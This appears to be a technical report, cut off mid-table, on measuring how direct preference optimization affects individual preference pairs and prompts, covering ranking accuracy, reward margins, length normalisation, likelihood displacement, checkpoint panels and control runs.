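# Measuring how the effects of preference fine-tuning differ from example to example

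## What preference fine-tuning changes, and why the average is not enough

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. A person, or a model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt and its two responses, labelled chosen and rejected, form a preference pair. Training on many such pairs shifts the model towards the kind of response that people pick. Developers usually report the result as a single number, such as the share of pairs the model ranks correctly or its win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a baseline's.

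Both numbers are means over examples. In this report, an example is the unit on which an evaluator measures a change, either a preference pair or a prompt to which the model writes its own response. The per-example effect is the change that training causes in the measure for one example, with positive values indicating improvement. The mean determines the total of these effects but not how they are distributed across examples.

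### From preference pairs to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good demonstrations. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect human choices between them and fit a reward model, a network that scores responses. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks one response over another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so equal scores give a probability of 50% and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the first-phase model.

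That frozen starting point is the reference model. The penalty is beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because a model trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

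Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the best model under the KL penalty has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by beta, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around. The reward of a response then equals beta times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and a loss on pairs remains:

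$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(i) - m_{\text{ref}}(i)\,]\big), \qquad m(i) = \log \pi(c_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi(r_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $c_i$ and $r_i$ are its chosen and rejected responses, and $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to a whole response. The subscript $\theta$ marks the current model and "ref" the reference model. The policy margin $m_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the current model. Subtracting the reference model's policy margin on the same pair and multiplying by beta gives the pair's reward margin. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the reward margin into a predicted probability that a rater picks the chosen response, and the loss is minus the log of that probability, averaged over all pairs.

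At the start of training the two models are identical, so every reward margin is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If beta is 0.1 and training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses by 10, the reward margin becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. With a beta of 0.5, the gap only has to widen by 2 to reach the same loss. A large beta therefore keeps the model near the reference. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that a small beta leaves the model free to over-optimize. He also describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimizers in current practice, where training takes many rounds.

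The loss depends on movement relative to the reference model, so it can fall substantially on a pair that the model still ranks wrongly. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. If training shifts the gap by 10 toward the chosen response, the loss more than halves, but the rejected response is still ahead by 10. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved that such a pair is ranked correctly only once its loss falls to a threshold set by beta and the reference model's error, which is about 0.13 for this pair. They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a public dataset of human preferences and followed 1,000 of its training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked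 wrongly. Most of the fall in average loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly, while a smaller group of pairs lost its correct ranking.

### Three populations on which to measure an effect

An evaluator can look for the effect of training in training pairs, held-out pairs, and answers to fresh prompts. Training pairs are the comparisons that the loss acted on directly, and held-out pairs are comparisons that the developer kept out of training. The text of both kinds of pair is fixed, so training changes only the probability that the model assigns to it. Fresh prompts are new requests that the model answers itself, so training changes the text of the answers, which a judge or an automatic checker then scores.

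How well a result on training pairs carries over to held-out pairs depends on where the held-out pairs come from. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the reward implicit in a DPO-trained model with an explicit reward model, using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training source, the two performed about equally, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the paper reports that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most across five shifted settings. Either the prompts or the responses can shift, for instance when another model wrote the responses, so held-out results should come with a note on exactly how the held-out pairs differ from the training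 pairs.

A model can learn to rank pairs of responses correctly and still be unable to write a correct response itself. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex once. The chosen response was such a route and the rejected one was not. The trained model's reward margins had the right sign on all training pairs and 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct cycle itself for graphs from either set. The explanation again involves the reference model. The paper proves that rewards can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while the probability of writing a correct one grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the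 reference model would have produced a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still do so only once in 45 million. The task is artificial, chosen because checking a cycle is easy and finding one is hard, and the gap is unlikely to be so extreme in everyday chat.

Ordinary preference data show a milder split between classifying pairs correctly and writing good responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models offline and online with a loss related to DPO's. Offline training used a fixed set of pairs, while online training used pairs that the model generated during training and a preference model labelled. The offline models came to classify 60 to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly. The online models stayed just under 50%, about chance level, but a larger judge model rated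 their responses higher at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Each accuracy estimate used 256 pairs, giving a standard error of about three percentage points, so sampling of pairs cannot explain the difference in accuracy. The models were small, though, with 770 million parameters.

In a DPO run by Chen and colleagues, the share of pairs with the chosen response ahead rose together with the win rate early on. Once the weights had moved further from the reference model, the share kept rising but the win rate fell, even as the loss on test pairs was still going down. Results on pairs may therefore be a fair guide to the model's own responses early in a run but a misleading one later. Chen and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both took the prompts for their win rates from the training data, so their experiments distinguish given responses from ones the model writes itself, but do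 not test what happens when the prompts are also new.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a more general reason for the split. A fixed set of pairs may contain responses that the model would almost never write, and each counts as much as a response the model writes all the time. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences and how often prompts and responses occur, and that a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate. This is a strong argument against judging a model's quality by fixed pairs, but a weaker one against using them to study training, where they provide exact log-probabilities and require no judge. Chen and colleagues defend their own use of pairs on similar grounds. The theorem is also limited here because it requires the score on a mixture of two kinds of prompt to equal the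 weighted average of the two scores, so win rate is still an average, though it may be the right thing to average.

### Three ways to gain 0.10

Statisticians who study treatments know that very different individual effects can produce the same average. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) shows four patterns of individual effects with a mean of 0.1: a constant effect, effects between 0 and 0.2, effects that vary widely and include losses, and large effects on a few individuals with none on the rest. The paper also describes a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, it might save 250 and harm nobody, or save 350 and kill 100.

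Nobody can observe these individual effects directly in medicine, because a patient cannot both take the drug and go without it. With language models, an evaluator can run the models from before and after training on the same pair or prompt. For log-probabilities on a fixed pair, this gives the effect of one training run almost exactly. For written answers, sampling and judging still add randomness. Another training run on the same data might also have affected different examples.

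Suppose an evaluator scores responses to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale before and after training, and the mean score rises by 0.10. Three hypothetical cases fit this result.

| Case | Shape of the gain | What happened to the 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Broad | All 100 gain 0.10 |
| B | Concentrated | 5 gain 2.0; 95 do not change |
| C | Offsetting | 60 gain 0.5; 40 lose 0.5 |

Assuming for now that the scores contain no noise, a developer deciding whether to release the model in case A has only the size of the gain to consider, because no prompt got worse. A tenth of a point may be too little for any user to notice, and the developer can weigh it against the cost and disruption of a release. The average should also be a good guide to the gain in use, since any other mix of these prompts would give 0.10 too.

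The interpretation of Case B depends on what the five prompts are. If they are all requests to write database queries, the release is a large improvement for people who write database queries and makes no difference to everyone else. The mean would then shrink to 0.02 if such requests made up 1% of real use, and double to 0.20 if they made up 10%. Reading the five responses by hand would also be useful, because five errors by the judge could have produced the entire gain.

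In case C, two users in five get a worse response than before. Losing half a point on small talk might be acceptable. But if the forty prompts include medical questions, or dangerous requests that the old model refused, a developer has good reason to hold the release back and train again with those prompts covered. Here too the mean depends on the mix of prompts, and the danger is greater because the average gain vanishes once the kinds of prompt that got worse responses make up half of actual use. Beyond that, the new model is worse on average. Gelman and colleagues make the same point about trials, where the average effect depends on which patients the researchers enrol.

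### Disagreement between people is a separate question

Much of the literature uses "heterogeneity" differently, to mean that the people who give the preferences want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) models this with user types, each with its own reward function. It shows that DPO, given unlimited data from such a population, ranks responses (relative to the reference model) by how often a random rater would prefer them to a random alternative. DPO can therefore favour a compromise that few people want much. In the paper's example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. DPO favours the medium summary, although its average reward across the types is the lowest.

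That work is about whose preferences a single model should follow. The per-example question is which examples improved, and by how much, once an evaluator has settled what counts as improvement. Even if raters agreed on every pair, training could still end in case C.

Chen and colleagues derived how far a perfectly optimized model would move on each pair if the data recorded the true share of people who prefer the chosen response and the Bradley-Terry model held. With beta at 0.1, the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses would widen by about 22 on a pair where 90% of people prefer the chosen response, and by about 4 where 60% do. Even ideal training would therefore affect pairs unequally, because people agree more about some pairs than others. Real training cannot follow this pattern closely, because most datasets hold only one rater's label or the majority's.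 Evaluators can also sort pairs by who labelled them. *MixDPO* (2026) did so for a one-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO on two datasets, and found that average preference margins differed widely between raters' education groups. Underrepresented groups tended to have lower margins, and an average over all comparisons hid this because those groups contributed few of them. Some of the spread may be chance, since small groups give noisier averages.

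### The order of the task

Telling the three cases apart on a real model takes several steps, in order. The evaluator first chooses a measure, since a wider reward margin does not guarantee a correct ranking, let alone a better response. The evaluator then records that measure for every example at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at a given training step), because the individual values cannot be recovered from a logged average. The next step is to describe how the effects vary across examples and test that variation against noise, because an erratic judge can make case A look just like case C. Differences that pass this test are worth explaining, first by finding which kinds of example changed and then by tracing the change back to the training pairs behind it, starting from the gradient of the DPO loss.

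## Choosing what to measure on each example

Every measure on a preference pair starts from the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. Evaluators combine these in different ways, often with the reference model's log-probabilities for the same responses, so the same pair can count as a gain under one measure and as a loss or no change under another. For new prompts, evaluators choose between a judge's score, a win against a baseline and a success rate over repeated samples.

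### Measures on a fixed pair

Suppose the chosen response to a prompt has 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and the rejected response has 100. A developer trains the model with DPO at a beta of 0.1, and the numbers change as follows.

| Quantity | Reference model | After training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −300 | −310 | −10 |
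| Log-probability of the rejected response | −180 | −210 | −30 |
| Policy margin, summed | −120 | −100 | +20 |
| Policy margin, per token | +0.30 | +0.55 | +0.25 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Ranking | wrong (0) | wrong (0) | 0 |
| Relative preference | tie (½) | right (1) | +½ |

The policy margin $m$ in the DPO loss is a summed one, since the log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. The per-token version $\bar m$ first divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, $|c_i|$ or $|r_i|$:

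$$\bar m_\theta(i) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid x_i)}{|c_i|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(r_i \mid x_i)}{|r_i|}$$

Two further scores reduce the margins to right or wrong. $R$ uses the sign of the summed policy margin and $A$ the sign of the reward margin $\rho$, with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

$$R(i) = \mathbf{1}[m_\theta(i) \ge 0], \qquad A(i) = \mathbf{1}[\rho_\theta(i) > 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\rho_\theta(i) = 0]$$

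Ranking accuracy is the mean of $R$ over all pairs, and relative preference accuracy is the mean of $A$.

The summed policy margin shows which of the two responses the model is more likely to write. It is −100 after training, so the rejected response is still more likely, and ranking accuracy counts the pair as wrong both before and after training. The reward margin measures how far training moved the pair. It rose to 2.0, so relative preference accuracy counts the pair as right, although the move was too small to make the chosen response the more likely of the two.

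Ties hardly affect ranking accuracy, where Chen and colleagues count them as correct, because two different responses almost never have exactly the same probability. But they matter for relative preference accuracy, because every pair is tied before training. Counting each tie as half correct gives the untrained model a score of 50% on any dataset. A score of 58% after training means that the gap moved towards the chosen response on 58% of pairs, not that the model ranks 58% of pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy because users sample from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model. That is a good reason for using it to study what the model will do, but an evaluator studying the effect of training also needs to measure changes in the gap that don't change the ranking.

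Between two checkpoints the reference term cancels, so the change in reward margin is beta times the change in summed policy margin, and both measures rank examples in the same order. They can still lead to different conclusions when runs use different betas or when the reference model changes. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one preference objective and then on a second. In each stage, training used the model from the start of that stage as its reference, but the evaluation used the original model throughout. If the evaluation reference had changed too, all reward margins would have restarted at zero in the second stage, hiding the gains from the first.

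Bhandari and colleagues report a case where the average margin and the share of improved pairs rank two training runs differently. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. After training on harmlessness alone, the mean reward margin on the helpfulness pairs was 0.761, but only 51.4% of those pairs had moved towards the chosen response. Training on helpfulness gave a lower mean, 0.622, but improved 67.3% of pairs. By the mean, harmlessness training taught helpfulness better, but the shares suggest that its gains were concentrated in some pairs or offset by losses in others, while the gains from helpfulness training were broader. Accuracy can also miss changes near the top of its range. When harmlessness training was followed by helpfulness training, the mean margin on harmlessness pairs grew from 14.1 to 16.9, while relative preference accuracy rose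 only from 95.6% to 95.9%.

### How response length distorts the numbers

In the worked example, the sign of the policy margin depends on whether the evaluator divides each response's log-probability by its length. Each additional token lowers the probability of a whole response, so the longer chosen response has a much lower summed log-probability than the rejected one, even though its tokens are more likely on average. Chen and colleagues computed ranking accuracy both ways for four public chat models on one validation set. The models ranked 40 to 42% of pairs correctly with summed log-probabilities and 53 to 54% with per-token averages.

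Dividing by length can also reverse the sign of an effect. If training raises the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response by 20 and that of a 20-token rejected response by 10, the summed margin rises by 10. Per token, the chosen response gains 0.1 and the rejected one gains 0.5, so the per-token margin falls by 0.4.

Summed margins also distort comparisons between pairs, because longer responses add up more per-token changes. Suppose 95 pairs have responses of 20 tokens and 5 pairs have responses of 500 tokens. Training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.05 and lowers that of every rejected token by the same amount. The summed effect is 2 on each short pair and 50 on each long one, so 5% of the pairs supply 57% of the total. The gain looks concentrated in those few pairs, although it is 0.1 per token on every pair.

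Per-token averages remove this distortion but don't correspond to how a model generates text. The model samples one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities. In the worked example, the chosen response has the better average, yet the trained model is e<sup>100</sup> times more likely to generate the rejected one. Averaging also dilutes small but decisive differences. If two 300-token solutions differ in a single digit, and training shifts the log-probability of that digit by 3, the shift changes the per-token average by 0.01.

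Summed margins suit questions about a single pair, such as whether its ranking has changed. Per-token margins are better for studying how a gain is spread over pairs of different lengths, and an evaluator can check the result by comparing summed effects among pairs of similar length. Bhandari and colleagues used summed log-probabilities for their average reward margins but per-token margins for their pair-level analysis, so length may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. They also subtracted the later margin from the earlier one, so a positive change in their pair-level results means the margin shrank.

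### Why to store the two log-probabilities separately

In the worked example, the policy margin improves by 20 even though the chosen response becomes about 22,000 times less likely. The chosen response's log-probability falls by 10, while the rejected response's falls by 30. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement, meaning that the chosen response's log-probability falls even as the preference loss goes down. They define it both for a single pair and for a dataset, using the average over pairs. The single-pair definition matters here because, in an average, rises on some pairs can hide falls on others.

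The DPO loss permits displacement because it depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, plotted the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss was lowest when the rejected response's probability approached zero, whatever happened to the chosen one's. For the same reference model with beta at 0.1, doubling the chosen response's probability to 0.8 and halving the rejected one's to 0.05 gives a loss of 0.63. Halving the chosen response's probability to 0.2 and cutting the rejected one's to 0.001 gives a lower loss of 0.52, even though the probability of writing something other than the two responses rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

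Real training runs show the same pattern, including on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a marked fall in the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that the probability of the chosen response rose briefly, then fell as training continued.

Researchers do not agree on the cause of displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair, which made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. After a step on a whole batch, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarity in meaning between responses, which lets an update for one pair affect others. But Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training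 on a single prompt with one-token responses, so it does not require other pairs. They attribute it to the pair itself and find that the chosen response's probability tends to fall more when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more alike. Both effects may operate in ordinary training, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the theory as still partial.

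Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen one loses. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the gaining responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When they trained Llama-3-8B to answer "Yes" rather than "No" to a prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" gained probability. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another possible outcome, in which probability concentrates on outputs that the model already favoured.

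A falling chosen log-probability is therefore a reason to sample new responses and read them, but it does not prove damage. An evaluator has to store the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately to notice the fall, because the margin alone does not show which one changed.

### A wide margin in a failing agent

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compared these measures with performance on a practical task. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, acted as a customer-service agent on tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools, for instance to look up or cancel a reservation. Tang built 161 preference pairs from the agent's own attempts. Each pair came from a point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, and the successful attempt's action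 was the chosen response. Tang then ran DPO in 16 configurations and reported details of three.

| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Reward margin | Accuracy | Performance as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Better in airline, retail and banking tasks |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking reward collapsed to 0.01 |
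| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Catastrophic forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

The chosen reward reflects how the log-probability of the chosen action changed relative to the reference model. A negative value means that training made a correct action less likely. The configuration with the widest margin and the highest accuracy was also the one that lost abilities it had before training. The first two rows differ only in the number of steps. Fifty more steps widened the margin by 1.1, but the chosen reward turned negative and the banking results collapsed. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found the sign of the chosen reward a better guide to which checkpoint to deploy than margin or accuracy.

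This is good evidence that an agent can fail despite a wide margin, but weaker evidence that zero is the right cutoff for the chosen reward. The deployed checkpoint cleared zero by only 0.03, the study covers one model without error bars, and the pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation. Longer or more aggressive training might have caused both the negative reward and the forgetting. The chosen reward in the table is an average, so it can be +0.03 even if the correct action lost probability on many pairs. Reporting the share of such pairs would also help.

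The prompt used for training and measurement should also match the one used in deployment. Tang trained the first version of his system on a bare prompt but deployed it with added guidance on which tools to call, and mean reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Log-probabilities computed without the deployed instructions may similarly misrepresent the effect of training in use.

### Measures on what the model writes

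For a fresh prompt, the simplest measure is the change in a judge's score, $s_i^{\text{after}} - s_i^{\text{before}}$. Another is the change in the result against a fixed baseline response, counting a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The two can disagree on the same prompt. If a response improves from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale and the baseline response scores 8, the score effect is +2 but the win effect is 0, because the response loses both times. Scores are suited to measuring how much a response improved, but wins are a better fit when the question is whether users would now choose it over a particular competitor.

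Chen and colleagues describe human comparison as the gold standard for win rates, but say that it is expensive and that its results depend on who the raters are. Model judges are cheaper but have their own biases, and several studies have found that they miss violations of instructions. A judge may also give a different verdict on the same response when the evaluation is repeated. Even so, measures on pairs cannot replace judging written responses, because ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge during training.

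Where a checker can mark an answer as right or wrong, an evaluator can sample $k$ answers to the same prompt and compute the success rate

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $j$ to prompt $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A prompt that goes from 2 correct answers in 8 to 5 in 8 has an effect of +0.375. One sample before and one after would often miss this change, and could also suggest a change where none took place. If a model solves a task 60% of the time both before and after training, a right answer followed by a wrong one will turn up in 24% of such comparisons.

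Tang used a measure of this kind, the mean reward on each task over three rounds of the benchmark. The deployed checkpoint did better than the same agent before DPO on 12 airline tasks and worse on 7. On retail tasks, it did better on 28 and worse on 18. The scale is coarse because a task scored pass or fail can only average 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 over three rounds. Tang ran the original baseline only once, so task-by-task comparisons with it are even coarser.

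The checker also has to test for the right outcome. Tang examined 170 telecom conversations that the simulated user had ended. In 114 of them, the agent earned the full reward even though the final database did not match the expected one, because the benchmark grades those tasks by other conditions. An evaluator who relied on the database check would have recorded those 114 conversations, two thirds of the total, as failures. Measures also disagreed in the airline tasks, where DPO raised the mean reward from 0.667 to 0.713 but the share of conversations in which every action matched the benchmark's annotations stayed at 46%.

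### What a yes/no threshold loses

Ranking accuracy, wins and refusal rates all place a cutoff on something that may vary continuously. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) recorded outcomes both with and without a cutoff. They asked four language models for the probability that each of two patients should get priority for treatment. Patient A always had a slightly better chance of benefiting. They then asked again with one sentence added, such as a statement that patient B was a primary caregiver and patient A had no dependents. The change came from the added sentence and not from fine-tuning, but the data have the same form as data on a training effect, with one value before and one after for each case.

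Gibson and colleagues counted a flip when patient B's probability rose from 0.5 or less to more than 0.5. The caregiver sentence shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities more on average than any other model-sentence pair in the study, but it flipped only 19% of that model's answers. It shifted GPT-5-mini less but flipped 81% of its answers. DeepSeek flipped less often because in some settings it had started with patient B well below 0.5. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 would count as a flip, while a much larger move from 0.20 to 0.45 would not. A low flip rate can therefore mean that the probabilities changed little or that they changed a lot without crossing 0.5.

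This definition also counts crossings in only one direction. A sentence describing patient B as an older adult tended to move the models towards patient A, and its flip rate was close to zero. An evaluator who counted only the examples that became right after fine-tuning would likewise miss those that became wrong.

Thresholds also reduce precision. Gibson and colleagues ran each setting 20 times and, from pilot data, expected to estimate the mean shift to within about 0.014 in the most sensitive settings. If the true flip rate were 20%, they could estimate it only to within about 18 percentage points from 20 runs, so they made the mean shift their main outcome.

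Flips still matter if a decision depends on the cutoff. In this study, the patient with the higher probability counted as the model's recommendation, so a flip would change who received treatment. Similarly, a user sees only whether a model refused a request, not how close the decision was. Continuous measures also register changes that affect no decision, such as a reward margin that grows from 14 to 17. Evaluators who record the continuous value don't have to choose between the two measures in advance, because they can apply a cutoff later, whereas they can't recover the size of a change from a yes or no.

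### Measures, uses and signs of failure

If an evaluator stores both responses' token counts and their log-probabilities under the current and reference models, they can compute every pair measure in this table later.

| Measure | Use it to find out | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy margin, summed | Which of two given responses the model is more likely to write | A few long pairs supply most of the average effect |
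| Policy margin, per token | How effects compare across pairs of different lengths | The effect has the opposite sign in the summed margin; a decisive difference of a few tokens almost vanishes |
| Reward margin | How far training moved a pair from the reference model | The margin grows while the chosen response loses probability; runs differ in beta or in reference model |
| Ranking accuracy | On how many pairs the model puts the chosen response first | Accuracy stays flat while margins move; the result depends on length normalisation |
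| Relative preference accuracy | On how many pairs training moved towards the chosen response | Accuracy is near 50% although the mean margin is large, or so near 100% that it cannot rise |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities, separately | Whether a margin grew because the chosen response rose or because the rejected one fell | The chosen response falls on many pairs, and sampled responses are worse |
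| Judge's score or win | Whether the model's own responses are better, or beat a competitor's | Scores and wins disagree; the judge reverses itself on the same response |
| Success rate over repeated samples | How reliably the model completes a task | There are too few samples per task; the checker rejects correct work |

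## Following the same examples across checkpoints

A measure such as the policy margin gives one number for one example under one model. Measuring the effect of training on an example takes two numbers, one from before training and one from after. Measuring at more checkpoints also shows when the value changed and whether the change lasted. For example, a model may rank two preference pairs correctly at the end of a run. It may have learned one early and kept it, while its ranking of the other kept flipping and happened to be correct when the run stopped.

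### Fixing the panel before training

The examples that an evaluator follows form a panel, survey researchers' term for a group of people they question repeatedly. The evaluator draws the panel at random before training starts, sampling training pairs, held-out pairs and fresh prompts separately, and gives each example a permanent identifier. An evaluator who chooses the panel after training will be tempted to pick examples that changed in an interesting way, which would make it impossible to judge how common the change was.

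The responses in fixed pairs also need to be chosen in advance. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), followed held-out prompts through DPO training, but paired them with responses that the final checkpoint had written. They then went back over earlier checkpoints to see whether each update made those responses more likely. This suits their question of how the model reached its final state, but it would not suit a measurement of improvement, because a model's final responses will usually have become more likely during training whether or not they are good.

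Their results also support using intermediate checkpoints, because comparing only the first and last models would not have shown a reversal that happened during training. On prompts from a different dataset than the training data, the part of the loss that raises the probability of chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers, while the part that lowers the probability of rejected responses moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed.

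The evaluator scores the whole panel at step 0, using the starting model, and again at every checkpoint. Only the weights should differ between scorings. The prompt text, system prompt and numerical precision stay the same. For written responses, the sampling temperature, length limit, judge and judge's instructions also stay the same. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, sampled from Gemma 2 at a temperature of 0.5 and from Llama 3 at 0.9. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between checkpoints of one model, but it makes the spread of scores harder to compare between models. Step 0 also provides a check on fixed pairs. If training starts from the reference model, every reward margin must be zero, and any other value points to a mistake such as a different prompt format in the two scorings.

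The results go into a table with one row for each combination of example, checkpoint and training seed. For a fixed pair, the row holds the two log-probabilities and the two token counts. For a fresh prompt, it holds the response and its score, and if the model answers several times, each answer gets its own row. Saving the response lets a different judge score it later. Averaging over seeds before saving would hide whether an example changed in every run or only in one. With 1,000 pairs, 20 checkpoints and three seeds, the table has 60,000 rows, which is still a small file.

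The number of checkpoints depends mostly on the compute available for scoring. Gao and colleagues wanted the exact step at which a model learned each pair, which requires scoring after every update. They followed 300 pairs through 40 runs, and some pairs were learned as late as step 948, so scoring every pair at every step up to that point would take about 11 million scorings. Most evaluators will save far fewer checkpoints. It makes sense to space them closely early in the run, since that may be the only period when rankings and written responses improve together.

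### Keeping the evaluation reference still

Many training recipes proceed in rounds, and each round may use the latest model as its new reference, which resets the reward margin to zero. Suppose a pair's summed policy margin is −20 at the start, −12 after one round and −15 after two, with beta at 0.1. The reward margin relative to the original model is 0.8 after the first round and 0.5 after the second. If the second round instead uses the model from the end of the first round as its reference, the reward margin after the second round is −0.3.

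Relative preference accuracy would count this pair as right against the original reference and wrong against the moving one. Both results are correct, because the model does better on the pair than it did before training, but the second round undid some of the gain. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of the entire training has to keep the original reference, as Bhandari and colleagues did in their two-stage experiment. The moving reference is still useful for understanding what a particular round did, because it is the one used in that round's loss. An evaluator who stores log-probabilities at the start of each round can compute both.

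### What a control run adds

A before-and-after comparison captures everything that happened during training. Some of it may have little to do with preferences. More training on conversations of any kind can make answers longer or more polished, for instance, and a judge may reward that. A control run starts from the same model and takes the same number of steps but leaves out the ingredient under study. If $y_i^0$ is the score of example $i$ at step 0, and $y_i^{\text{pref}}$ and $y_i^{\text{ctrl}}$ are its scores after preference training and after the control run, the effect beyond the control is

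$$\big(y_i^{\text{pref}} - y_i^{0}\big) - \big(y_i^{\text{ctrl}} - y_i^{0}\big) = y_i^{\text{pref}} - y_i^{\text{ctrl}}$$

If a response gains 0.5 points after DPO and 0.3 after the control run, only 0.2 points come from the ingredient that the control run leaves out. The starting score cancels in this subtraction, but the evaluator still needs the score at step 0 to see where the example began.

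One common control is further supervised training on the chosen responses alone, which shows how much of an effect comes from exposure to good text. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models this way and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. They found this unsurprising because the model never sees the rejected responses and so learns nothing about which response is better. A large rise after DPO would therefore be hard to attribute to exposure.

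Another control uses the same pairs but swaps the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of them. The model trains on the same text with the same loss, but has no consistent preference to learn. If both responses become less probable in this run too, the real labels did not cause the drop. The control is harder to interpret on the training pairs, because the loss still favors whichever response is labeled as chosen, so the comparison should use held-out pairs and new prompts. Control runs also vary by chance between seeds, so one run of each kind is rarely enough.

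### Groups, learned steps and forgetting

Once the table is complete, the evaluator needs a few numbers to describe each trajectory. The four pairs below are hypothetical. Beta is 0.1, and the policy margins are summed.

| Pair | Policy margin at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | Group at step 500 | Ranked correctly for good from | Times forgotten | Reward margin above 0.4 for good from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
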